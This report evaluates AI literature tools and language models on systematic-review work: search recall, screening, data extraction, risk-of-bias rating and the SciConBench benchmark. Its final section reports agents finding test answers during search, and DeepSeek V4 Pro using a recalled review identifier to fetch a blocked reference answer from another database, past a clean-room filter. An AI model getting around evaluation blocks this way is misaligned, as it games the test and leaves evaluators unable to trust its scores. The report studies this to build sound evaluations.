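Of Elicit's 125 misses, 61% came from search, 27% from screening and 12% from coverage. Paywalls probably mattered little during search, because Elicit chose the 500 papers by title and abstract, and 51 of the 76 studies it ranked too low were open access. Better ranking could have recovered many of these studies without a better language model.

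Older versions of Elicit did worse. Lau and Golder cite a test from April 2023 in which Elicit found 3 of 17 studies. Meliante, Coco and colleagues searched with Elicit in February 2023 and found 26 of the 106 studies in four glaucoma reviews (*Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method*, 2025).

The newest figure, an average recall of 95.0%, is far higher. It comes from *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* (November 2026), by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, who work for Pfizer and Elicit. They measured recall on 888 reviews from Cochrane, a publisher of medical reviews known for strict methods. They used each review's title as the query and counted only included studies with a DOI, a permanent identifier that most journal articles have. This leaves out many of the reports and older papers that a tool is most likely to lack.

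The researchers also do not state in the abstract how many results per query they counted. In Lau and Golder's two Cochrane reviews, the top 500 results contained 66% of the relevant studies. Elicit's search may have improved greatly since then, but a longer list would also raise recall, and Elicit can now collect up to 40,000 papers for one review.

Elicit's test on 5,486 BioASQ questions shows how much the length of the list matters. These are the average shares of the experts' papers that each service found:

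| Service | First 10 results | First 20 | First 50 | First 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit | 39.0% | 48.3% | 60.3% | 70.8% |
| Consensus | 36.9% | 43.4% | – | – |
| OpenAlex, keyword search | 28.6% | 36.4% | 47.4% | 63.0% |
| Google Scholar | 28.7% | 33.3% | 40.6% | 50.2% |
| Semantic Scholar | 25.4% | 31.1% | 39.7% | 53.5% |

Consensus returned at most 20 results and performed similarly to Elicit. Elicit's lead over Semantic Scholar probably has little to do with coverage. Booth reports in *A Discussion of Agentic Tools for Literature Identification* that Elicit and Consensus are both built on Semantic Scholar's data, and that Consensus also uses OpenAlex, another open index. The lead more likely comes from ranking and from the queries, since Elicit received the full question and Semantic Scholar received keywords written by a language model. Because these tools share data, a reviewer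 who searches several of them may gain less than the number of searches suggests.

Reviewers can also use Semantic Scholar's citation graph to find papers that cite, or are cited by, the ones they already have. *Automated citation searching in systematic review production* simulated this with Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Citation searching found a median of 35.8% of the relevant studies. Its precision was 2.6%, compared with 0.8% for the reviews' original searches. Like Elicit in early 2025, it found too few of the relevant studies to replace a database search but could add to one.

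### Why high precision is not enough

Elicit's results were good for a first look at a topic. On breast reconstruction, 16 of the 45 papers it selected were relevant. The original team screened 6,308 records to find 41 relevant papers. Lau and Golder recommend Elicit for tasks such as planning a review, estimating its cost or finding a few papers from which to build a proper search.

Missing studies can change the effect that a systematic review estimates. Suppose ten equally large trials have tested a drug. In four, it lowered blood pressure by 10 points, and in six it had no effect, so the average is 4 points. A search that returns only the four successful trials has a precision of 100% and a recall of 40%, and a review based on that search would report an effect of 10 points.

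Even if the missing trials were a random selection, the estimate would be less certain. If a review includes a share $r$ of equally informative trials, its confidence interval is about $1/\sqrt{r}$ times as wide as it would be with all of them. At Elicit's average recall of 39.5%, it is about 1.6 times as wide. Lau and Golder cite a minimum recall of 90% for systematic reviews. Low recall is also hard for users to notice because the missing papers don't appear in the results.

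### Does a repeated search give the same papers?

Reviewers can publish the query for a keyword search so that others can repeat it. Lau and Golder could not do this for Elicit's search because the tool did not show how it chose the 500 papers. They also did not repeat the searches to measure how much the results varied.

*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* reports that when different users ran the same search in general chat tools, the papers they got overlapped little. Asking for more articles mostly returned ones the tool had already listed, which could lead a user to conclude that there were no more to find.

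Elicit acknowledges that its semantic (embedding) search is less transparent and less reproducible than keyword search. In 2026 it added keyword searches of PubMed and its own collection. It now recommends starting with these, then using semantic search to find papers they miss. The repeatable part of this process is therefore a conventional database search, which needs no language model once someone has written the query.

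### Screening papers

In March 2025, Elicit announced that it "correctly screens in 94% of papers". This figure is the share of relevant papers that it kept (recall), not the share of all its decisions that were right. For relevant papers, Elicit had a language model list papers that each of 58 published reviews had included. For irrelevant papers, it ran the reviews' questions through Consensus and removed results that seemed too relevant. Elicit's screening kept 93.6% of the relevant papers and rejected 62.8% of the irrelevant ones (specificity).

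Tang and colleagues tested a newer version on abstracts from 108 Cochrane reviews and found a recall of 96.9% and a specificity of 92.5%. Applying both sets of rates to the 6,308 records of the breast reconstruction review shows what they would mean in practice:

| Screening method | Relevant papers kept (of 41) | Irrelevant papers kept (of 6,267) | Decisions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
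| Elicit, 2025 rates | 38 | 2,331 | 63.0% |
| Elicit, 2026 rates | 40 | 470 | 92.5% |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 99.4% |

The percentage of correct decisions is a poor measure of screening because a method that rejects every paper gets the best score. Precision also depends on the share of papers in the collection that are relevant. Tang and colleagues report 70.1% precision on a test set in which 15% of papers were relevant. If relevant and irrelevant papers were accepted at the same rates in the breast reconstruction review, where fewer than 1% of papers were relevant, precision would be about 8%.

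Lau and Golder's independent results were worse. Elicit kept 81 (70%) of the 115 relevant studies in its top 500 lists. It did best on the fertility review (36 of 40), which had clear-cut criteria, and worst on exercise programmes (13 of 24). Elicit often rejected a paper because the abstract left something unclear, such as the participants' exact ages or whether the study took place in the UK. Human screeners usually keep such papers until they have read the full text.

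Some of the errors were inconsistencies. Elicit accepted nine papers published before 2015, although the criteria excluded them. A date filter would have prevented this. Elicit also listed one paper twice and gave the copies scores of 4.1 and 4.8, so it rejected one and accepted the other.

Accuracy depends on the criteria for selecting papers as well as the model's judgment. According to Elicit, badly generated criteria, which a careful user could have corrected, caused about half of its wrong rejections of relevant papers in its 2025 test.

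Coverage becomes a bigger problem when reviewers screen full texts. In July 2026, *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages* used Elicit to rank 5,000 records and select 20 for full-text screening. Elicit had no full text for ten of them. The reviewer judged six of the ten potentially relevant and had to obtain them separately. None met all the criteria, though three were useful as related evidence.

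Tang and colleagues report that, with full texts available, the tool had a recall of 99.5% and a specificity of 70.1%. It therefore kept almost every paper it should have, but it also kept about three in ten of the papers that the Cochrane reviewers had excluded.

### Extracting data

Elicit's 2025 evaluation also reports 94% accuracy for data extraction. The test compared Elicit's answers to standard questions, such as how many people took part in a study, with 128 carefully checked answers. A language model judged whether the answers matched. In an earlier check, such judgments had agreed with human ones 89% of the time, so the grader may have made more mistakes than the extraction itself. Elicit also cites VDI/VDE, a German consulting firm, which found 9 errors in 1,511 extracted values.

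Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, got results that look very different. The researchers, based mainly in St. Gallen in Switzerland, uploaded 20 randomised trials in 2024 and compared Elicit's answers with summaries that trained reviewers had written for a nursing website. Each row shows how the 20 answers compared with the human ones:

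| Information | More complete | Equal | Important details missing | Different or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study design | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study objectives | 3 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Outcome measured | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Number of participants | 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Sample characteristics | 9 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Interventions | 1 | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| Effects of the intervention | 1 | 0 | 19 | 0 |

Elicit's answers were at least as complete as the human ones 50% of the time and free of wrong information 96% of the time. Most of its errors were omissions, and they were most common for the effects, which a review needs most. Another human reviewer might also have left out some of the missing details.

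Part of the problem was that Elicit could not yet read figures, and five of the trials presented data in figures. The company says Elicit can now extract data from charts and diagrams.

In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) refined their prompts before testing them. For each of seven reviews from the life and environmental sciences, they used eight articles to develop the prompts and eight others to test them. They revised each prompt until its accuracy exceeded 87% or they had made five attempts. Of 90 prompts, 70 reached the target, but accuracy tended to be lower on the test articles.

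A drop like this is to be expected with so few articles. If a prompt extracts one value per article, it passes by getting at least seven of eight right. A prompt that is right 80% of the time would do so with probability

$$8(0.8)^7(0.2)+(0.8)^8\approx 0.50$$

Many prompts could therefore pass partly by luck, and revising them on the same eight articles gives them further chances.

Lagisz and colleagues also repeated the extractions from different user accounts. The values agreed in 90% of cases, but the supporting quotes matched in only 46% and the stated reasoning in 30%. In Elicit's high-accuracy mode, the values matched in 77% of cases, the quotes in 10% and the reasoning in none. These figures measure agreement, so they do not show that the high-accuracy mode was less accurate. A team should save the output, because a second run may give different values, or the same values with different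 supporting quotes. Elicit gave the researchers free access but had no part in designing the study.

### Why the percentages differ

Studies report that about 50% to 99% of extracted data is correct, partly because they test the extraction of different kinds of data. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), a language model's accuracy was 83% to 100% for citation details, depending on the instructions, but only 10% to 16% for key findings. The human reviewer marked 206 relevant excerpts, while the model returned 26 or 47.

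Reported accuracy also depends on the scoring rules. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) report 92% recall for Elicit on 30 articles, but they accepted answers with one missing data point. Of Elicit's 90 answers, 80 (89%) were complete.

| Test of Elicit | Information extracted | What counted as correct | Result |
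|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, 2026 | Methods, participants, interventions | Agreed with the Cochrane tables | 95.6% |
| Elicit, 2025 | Standard details | A language model judged it a match | 94% |
| Helms Andersen and colleagues | Population, design, one main outcome | At most one data point missing | 92% |
| Meliante and colleagues | All columns of four reviews' tables | Accurate and precise | 51.4% |
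| Bianchi and colleagues | Seven items, including effects | At least as complete as the human answer | 50% |

Elicit's newest version scored highest, but that test left out the trials' results. Helms Andersen and colleagues found that Elicit's recall was 100% on population and study design and 77% on the outcome specific to each review. Meliante and colleagues tested the oldest version, from 2023, and found that 14% of its answers were correct but lacked detail, 22% were missing and 12% were wrong.

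The human answers contain mistakes as well. Elicit helped Lagisz and colleagues find eight in theirs, though these were under 1% of the data.

### What does a specialised tool add to a chatbot?

When a researcher supplies the papers, comparing Elicit with a general chatbot tests only how well each reads them. In July 2024, Helms Andersen and colleagues gave the same 30 PDFs and prompts to Elicit and to ChatGPT with GPT-4o. Recall was 92% for Elicit and 89% for ChatGPT, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Elicit invented or garbled data in four answers and ChatGPT in three, for example by giving a number that was not in the paper or attaching a real number to the wrong label.

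ChatGPT and Elicit tended to make different mistakes. Most of the errors only ChatGPT made came from running text, and most of the errors only Elicit made came from tables. At least one tool made an error on 20 of the 90 items, but they made the same error on only one. Comparing their answers would therefore have revealed the errors on the other 19. A researcher could also get this benefit by comparing two general models.

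In tests by Meliante and colleagues, ChatPDF, a chatbot for asking questions about uploaded papers, was 60.3% accurate and Elicit was 51.4% accurate. However, Elicit cites a study from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in which Elicit gave better answers than two setups using GPT-4 Turbo. All these comparisons used models that are now old.

*Fit for Purpose?*, a November 2026 paper by Cichewicz, Sauca and Kallmes, tested newer systems. It compared Nested Knowledge, a tool for systematic reviews, with Claude Opus 4.7 on five lung cancer trials. All three authors work for the company that sells Nested Knowledge.

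| Data | Nested Knowledge | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Study characteristics | 86.2% | 90.0% |
| Patient characteristics | 86.8% | 84.6% |
| Efficacy, in the rows extracted | 79.6% | 68.3% |
| Efficacy, counting omitted rows as errors | 39.3% | 19.4% |

Claude, the general model, did about as well as the specialised tool on simple descriptions but worse on treatment results. It left out 55 rows of data about patient subgroups, compared with 41 for the specialised tool, and merged table cells incorrectly 38 times.

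The setup may explain some of Claude's disadvantage. Claude received all five trials in one batch, with a template taken from Nested Knowledge's output, and its answers were weaker for the later trials. Giving it one trial at a time might have helped. If so, part of the specialised tool's advantage comes from dividing the work sensibly, which a researcher can also do with any chatbot.

A specialised tool may also add value by helping reviewers specify what to extract. In *EviStreams* (2026), reviewers define exactly what belongs in each field and test the definitions on a few papers. These definitions affected extraction quality far more than the choice of model did, across four sets of clinical papers and models from three developers. Clear definitions might also have prevented many of the omissions that Bianchi and colleagues found.

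*EviSearch* (2026) has several agents extract the same data from clinical trials. The system was no more accurate than its best single agent, but it links each value to its source and flags disagreements between the agents, so people can first check the values most likely to be wrong. Elicit also links each value to a quote or table, which serves a similar purpose. These links don't require a stronger model, but someone has to check them.

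## Can AI tools judge study quality and strength of evidence?

A tool can extract a trial's result correctly and still mislead its user if the researchers ran the trial badly. Reviewers therefore judge how likely each study is to be biased, and then how far they can trust the combined evidence on a question.

### Bias in a single trial

For randomised trials, the standard instrument is RoB 2, the second version of Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool. Reviewers answer up to 22 "signalling questions" in five domains:

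| Domain | Example of a problem |
|---|---|
| 1. Randomisation | Doctors can foresee which treatment the next patient will get |
| 2. Deviations from the intended treatment | Patients who know they are on placebo get the drug elsewhere |
| 3. Missing outcome data | Patients with side effects drop out |
| 4. Measurement of the outcome | Staff who know the treatment rate the patient's recovery |
| 5. Selection of the reported result | Researchers measured three outcomes and reported the most favourable |

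A flowchart turns the answers in each domain into a rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". The overall rating is usually the worst domain rating, although several ratings of "some concerns" can add up to "high risk".

The first problem in the table is poor allocation concealment. Suppose a drug has no effect, and 20% of frail patients and 10% of other patients die during a trial. The hospital has a properly random list, but the doctor who enrols patients can see it and tends to wait for a placebo slot before enrolling someone frail. If 30% of the drug group and 70% of the placebo group end up frail, the expected death rates are

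$$0.3\times 20\%+0.7\times 10\%=13\%\quad\text{and}\quad 0.7\times 20\%+0.3\times 10\%=17\%$$

The useless drug appears to prevent four deaths per 100 patients, and the paper can truthfully call the trial randomised. To detect the problem, a reviewer needs to know who could see the list.

Papers often leave out details needed to judge a trial's risk of bias, and experts disagree about how to treat the omission. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cochrane review that gave one such trial the benefit of the doubt because "an experienced investigator and clinical trial network" had run it. The paper's own three reviewers did not make such assumptions. Across 40 trials, they agreed with the Cochrane ratings 80% of the time on randomisation and 67.5% on measurement of the outcome.

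### Certainty across studies

GRADE, a system that many guideline panels use, rates the whole body of evidence on an outcome as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons:

- The studies have a high risk of bias.
- Their results conflict (inconsistency).
- They examined different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the question (indirectness).
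- They have too little data to rule out a different conclusion (imprecision).
- Unfavourable results have probably gone unpublished (publication bias).

Reviewers can also raise the rating, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have made it look smaller than it is. Studies of cancer in astronauts, for example, are observational, so they start with a low rating. Few people have flown in space and fewer of them have died of cancer, so imprecision would probably lower the rating to very low.

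Researchers outside medicine can adapt the system. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of machine-learning methods, started comparisons between methods at low certainty, partly because the original researchers chose their own baselines. Every comparison ended at low or very low certainty.

### What the tools show instead

Literature tools rely instead on information that is easier to obtain. All three use citation counts, and Consensus also uses study-design labels, journal reputation and its Consensus Meter.

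Study design is a weak substitute for appraisal. For example, *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 randomised trials, which would all get the same label if classified by design. A panel of human reviewers rated 15 of them as having a low risk of bias, 24 as raising some concerns and 11 as high risk.

A journal's rank reflects its papers on average and is weak evidence about any one of them. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found that meta-analyses in high-impact journals often assessed blinding incorrectly. Citation counts grow with a paper's age and the popularity of its topic, and critics who cite a flawed paper raise its count too.

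Counting papers for and against can mislead even when every study is sound. Suppose that in each of five trials, 14% of the 200 people given a drug have a heart attack, compared with 20% of the 200 given a placebo. The difference is 6 percentage points, but with so few patients its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.3 to 13.3. Each paper therefore reports no significant effect, and a count would probably show five papers against the drug and none for it. Combining the five trials leaves the difference at 6 points but narrows the interval to between 2.7 and 9.3, which is good evidence that the drug works.

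A count can also make a useless drug look effective. Suppose eight trials with 50 patients each and poor allocation concealment show a benefit of 10 points, while two well-run trials with 2,000 patients each show none. By count, 80% of the trials favour the drug. Weighting the trials by number of patients reduces the average benefit to 0.9 points, and leaving out the flawed trials reduces it to zero. A meter can show how authors' conclusions are divided, but it can't replace the judgments that RoB 2 and GRADE require.

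### Do models agree with experts?

Gandhi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 apply RoB 2 to their 50 trials, which came from 50 published reviews. The panel rated the same trials without seeing the reviews' ratings and settled its disagreements by discussion. The model's overall rating matched the panel's for 46% of the trials.

With only three possible ratings, some matches will occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

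$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Given how often o3 and the panel used each rating, they would have agreed by chance on 35% of the trials, so kappa is (0.46 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35) = 0.17. Gandhi and colleagues used a weighted version, which penalises confusing "low risk" with "high risk" more than confusing "low risk" with "some concerns", and obtained 0.23. By convention, 0.21 to 0.40 is fair agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial.

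| Weighted kappa | o3 and the panel | Published reviews and the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Randomisation | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| 2. Deviations from treatment | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 3. Missing data | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 4. Measurement | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 5. Selective reporting | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Overall | 0.23 | 0.36 |

The second column is the fairer standard because it shows how well two groups of people agreed. By that standard, o3 did worse overall but better in three domains. With 50 trials, most of these differences could be due to chance. o3 was stricter, rating 34% of the trials as high risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the published reviews.

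Nyrhi and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on 100 trials from meta-analyses in leading medical journals. The models' agreement (kappa) on the overall RoB 2 rating was between 0.06 and 0.13, while the team put typical agreement between trained people at 0.15 to 0.20. On another 100 trials rated with the older and simpler RoB 1, the models reached 0.27 to 0.39. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* places GPT-4o's overall agreement above that of some pairs of human reviewers but below that of the best pairs, who agree about 80% of the time.

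When people agree this little, even an excellent model can't score highly against one team's ratings. People can agree more if they share a standard. The members of Gandhi's panel had a kappa of 0.56 with one another on the overall rating before their discussions. A review team could therefore give a model the team's rules for unclear cases, such as what to assume when a paper doesn't mention concealment.

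Some reviewers already use models for a first assessment. *Efficacy and Safety of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* used four AI systems to assess each trial and Claude Opus 4.5 to reconcile the results, which the research team then reviewed. The team did not measure how well the systems agreed. Even high agreement would be weak evidence of accuracy, because similar models may well make the same mistakes. Two of the systems were Claude models, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and a Microsoft product based on GPT-5.

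### Newer models on the same trials

Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, tested three OpenAI models on the same 97 trials from one Cochrane review of mental-health programmes. These are their weighted kappas with the Cochrane reviewers:

| Domain | GPT-3.5 | o3-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Randomisation | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
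| 2. Deviations from treatment | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 3. Missing data | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 4. Measurement | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 5. Selective reporting | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Overall | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.78 |

GPT-5 was hardly better than GPT-3.5 on individual domains, but it agreed with the reviewers far more often on the overall rating, perhaps because it was better at combining the domain ratings. The high figures may not carry over to other reviews, because one team rated all 97 trials, presumably by consistent rules. That team published its review in 2023, so the ratings may also be in newer models' training data.

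Liang and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on the same trial reports. Its accuracy fell from 89.5% to 77.7% on a lenient measure that merges neighbouring answers. GPT-5 therefore needed reasoning to do well. But GPT-3.5, which does no separate reasoning before it answers, averaged about 89% across the five domains, so it's unclear how much reasoning the task requires in general.

The models did not always give a sound explanation when they chose the correct rating. When another copy of GPT-5 checked their answers and explanations against passages from the trial reports, it found support for only 60% to 65% of them. Some of the rest may have had support elsewhere in the reports, since the supported share rose when the checker received more passages.

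### Missing text or poor judgment?

Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *ROBOTO2*, varied both the model and the amount of text, so their results show how much each contributed. The models answered RoB 2's questions about 245 trials in children, using either the paragraphs that a search had selected or the whole paper. The table gives F1 scores:

| Text supplied | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
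|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Five paragraphs | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Whole paper | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Replacing one paragraph with the whole paper added 0.11 or 0.12 to each model's score. Replacing Llama with Claude added 0.10 to 0.12, regardless of the text provided. Providing the whole paper and using a better model improved scores by about the same amount here, and neither reduced the gain from the other. The older GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.58 with one paragraph to 0.53 with five.

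Models make many errors even when they have found the right facts. Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, examined 74 disagreements between o3-mini and Cochrane reviewers on 29 trials. In 55 (74%), the model had extracted the same key facts as the reviewers but judged them differently. In an example from Huang, Lai and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly quoted that a psychologist had generated the list with Excel's random-number function, but then answered that the paper gave no information about whether the list was random.

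Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, measured such errors in ten newer models. They looked at cases in which a model had picked out nearly the same passage as the experts, and counted how often its rating was still wrong:

| Model | Wrong rating despite the right passage |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.9% |
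| GPT 5.1 | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.2% |
| Baichuan M2 | 40.1% |

This part of the test used RoB 1, and other experts might have agreed with the model on some of the ratings counted as wrong. Still, better search could not have prevented these errors.

A program can also prevent errors in applying RoB 2's rules. The same researchers checked whether each model's domain ratings followed from its own answers under those rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro was consistent in 95%, 58%, 88%, 97% and 99% of cases in the five domains. If the domains were independent, it would be consistent in all five only 47% of the time (the product of these rates), close to the 45% that the researchers report for the whole process. Ordinary software can apply the rules instead of the model, as it does in ROBOTO2.

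In the experiment by Huang, Lai and colleagues, Claude's agreement with the reviewers on one version of domain 2 rose from 55% to 95% when a program applied the flowchart. However, the reviewers had rated 19 of those 20 trials as high risk, so a program that always answered "high risk" would also have scored 95%. On the more common version of the domain, agreement rose only from 65% to 67.5%.

### Rating the strength of evidence

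Rating a whole body of evidence is harder to automate than rating one trial. Chintalapati and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Suster and colleagues in which automatic assessment worked well for some factors that affect quality but not for others, because there was too little training data.

More recent results are mixed. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested 22 open models with up to 70 billion weights on 20,611 clinical claims with known evidence grades on a four-level scale. The grades the models stated were no better than chance. A simple statistical method applied to the models' internal activations did better, with a median score of 71.8 where chance is 50. The activations therefore contained some information about evidence strength that the stated grades did not reflect, though part of it may have come from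 the wording of the claims. This information was no clearer in larger models. The test used single claims instead of full sets of studies, so it is only a rough guide to how well models would apply GRADE.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, which concerns research on microbes and cancer. Most of their ratings of evidence strength were within one level of the experts' consensus on a five-level scale. This standard is lenient because two people choosing levels at random would meet it 52% of the time. The comparison covered only 24 ratings.

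### Explaining why experts rejected a study

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) is a set of about 1,900 biology research tasks from Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI research agents. One part, SourceQuality, tests whether a model can identify why a study is unsuitable for a research question. Its 150 questions come from 100 systematic reviews that gave reasons for excluding studies. Each question names a study and a research question, and the model must say why experts excluded the study.

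Edison Scientific's *SourceQuality* leaderboard gives these results from March 2026, when the models received the paper as a file:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.3% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.0% | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.7% | 67.3% |

On SourceQuality, five models averaged 75.1% without tools and 73.5% with them. Across the whole benchmark, tools raised the same models' average from 36.1% to 54.9%, according to Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard. The choice of model affected SourceQuality scores much more than tools did.

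These results do not rule out that web search would help. The leaderboard labels the tool runs on SourceQuality "code", whereas those in Edison Scientific's *ProtocolQA2* are labeled "tools", so the models tested on SourceQuality may have been able to run programs but not search the web.

The task is also easier than appraisal in one respect, because the question includes the fact that experts rejected the study, while a reviewer has to notice the problem without that hint. Some exclusions concern relevance, such as a study of the wrong patients, so a high score doesn't show that a model can judge risk of bias.

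### What search can add

Reviewers need some information that is not in the paper. To judge selective reporting, they compare the published outcomes with those the researchers registered before the trial. Gandhi's panel looked up these registry entries whenever it could. In tests by Nyrhi and colleagues in early 2025, all four models failed to retrieve publicly available protocols, even after correctly identifying the registration number.

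Newer models are much better at finding such records. The best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 93.3% on TrialQA, the part of LABBench2 that requires finding a specific clinical trial. Laurent and colleagues report that tools helped substantially on this task.

Having the protocol may not be enough, though. Nyrhi and colleagues simulated a perfect search by giving the models the experts' rating for selective reporting wherever a protocol was missing. o3's overall kappa stayed at about 0.05, and the model was still too strict in the other domains.

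Search can supply evidence for several such judgments, but in each case someone still has to interpret it:

| Question | What search can find | What remains to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers conceal the allocation? | Protocol, earlier paper on the trial's methods | What to assume if neither mentions it |
| Did they report selectively? | Registered outcomes and dates | Whether a change had a good reason |
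| Are results missing from the literature? | Registered trials without a publication | Whether they could change the conclusion |
| Do the studies fit the question? | Details of patients and treatments | Whether the differences matter |

Detecting retractions depends even more on search, because a model can't infer that a paper was retracted if the text carries no notice. RoB 2 doesn't solve this problem because it assesses the methods that a paper reports, so an invented trial with a well-written methods section can be rated as having a low risk of bias.

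After Lai and colleagues had finished their tests, a journal retracted one of the 29 trials in their study, so neither the model nor the Cochrane reviewers could have taken the retraction into account. A tool with an outdated index would have the same problem with any recent retraction, as would a researcher who uploads an old PDF.

A tool can catch most known retractions by checking each paper's identifier against a current list before the model reads it. This check needs no language model. A meta-analysis that has not been retracted may still include a retracted trial. To find it, a tool would have to check every included study, which a citation graph makes possible. Someone would then have to recalculate the result without that trial and decide whether the conclusion still holds.

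## Can tools with search reach the conclusions of expert reviews?

At the end of a systematic review, the reviewers combine the studies into a conclusion about what the evidence shows and how certain it is. Testing whether a tool can do the same is hard because the correct answers usually come from published reviews, which a tool with web search can find and copy. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, therefore blocked access to the reviews during their test. Their benchmark, SciConBench, takes its questions and reference answers from Cochrane reviews and had 9,214 questions by October 2026.

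### How SciConBench scores a conclusion

A language model turned each review's stated objectives into a question, and the authors' conclusions became the reference answer. Each tool had to answer in a paragraph. Other models then split the tool's answer and the reference answer into single-fact statements, and GPT-5.4 mini compared the two sets.

Suppose a tool's answer contains $n$ facts, of which the review supports $S$ and contradicts $C$, and the answer covers $M$ of the $m$ facts in the reviewers' conclusions. Then

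$$P=\frac{S}{n}\left(1-\frac{C}{n}\right),\qquad R=\frac{M}{m},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is factual precision and $R$ is factual recall. In an invented example, a review concludes that exercise slightly reduces knee pain, that it makes little difference to quality of life, that its effect on falls is very uncertain, and that no trial reported harms. A tool's answer contains five facts:

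| The tool's statement | Compared with the review |
|---|---|
| Exercise slightly reduces knee pain | Supported |
| Its effect on falls is very uncertain | Supported |
| It improves quality of life | Contradicted |
| The benefit lasts at least a year | Not in the review |
| Supervised classes work better than exercise at home | Not in the review |

Precision is 2/5 × 4/5 = 0.32, recall is 2/4 = 0.5, and F1 is 0.39. The last two statements may be true, but leaving them out would raise F1 to 0.47.

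The labels are also uncertain. Two doctors who labelled the same facts agreed 69% of the time for precision and 83% for recall. GPT-5.4 mini agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. It sometimes failed to recognise that two clinical terms meant the same thing, which could lower the scores of models that paraphrase more.

### Keeping the answer out of the search results

Search agents often find test answers online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this with medical questions. Gemini Deep Research opened pages that contained both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 exam questions. The researchers also followed Tongyi-DeepResearch step by step. On one set of questions, it had the right answer 19% of the time just before it read a page with the answer, and 79% of the time one step later. (Steps at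 which it had not yet given an answer counted as wrong.)

Wang and colleagues estimate that the effect on total scores was much smaller, at most about 4 percentage points. Leaked answers add little to a model's score when it would have answered correctly anyway. Gemini Deep Research, for example, answered 97 of the 100 exam questions correctly without search and 99 with it.

A clean-room evaluation lets models search the web but blocks pages that contain the reference answer. SciConBench does this with software called SciConHarness, which gives models Google search, a search of passages from papers, and a tool that summarises web pages. In clean-room mode, SciConHarness removes search results that come from Cochrane's websites, have "Cochrane" or the review's title in their titles, or were published after the review. It also withholds pages whose text contains "Cochrane" or the review's title.

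Jung and colleagues checked 150 search results and pages by hand. The filter had blocked about 97% of those that revealed the answer, including every copy of the reviews. About 7% of what it blocked was harmless. Other systematic reviews often mention Cochrane, for instance because their authors searched its library, so the filter probably hid some useful sources.

The tools could still find some answers. An earlier edition of a review can have a different title and may reach nearly the same conclusions. DeepSeek V4 Pro recalled a review's identifier from its training and used it to request the article from another database. The researchers then blocked such requests.

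### How much of the gain came from the finished review?

The main comparison used 268 reviews published after the training data of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro ended. These are the F1 scores of all seven models that ran with no search, with open search and in the clean room:

| Model | No search | Open search | Clean-room search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
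| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |
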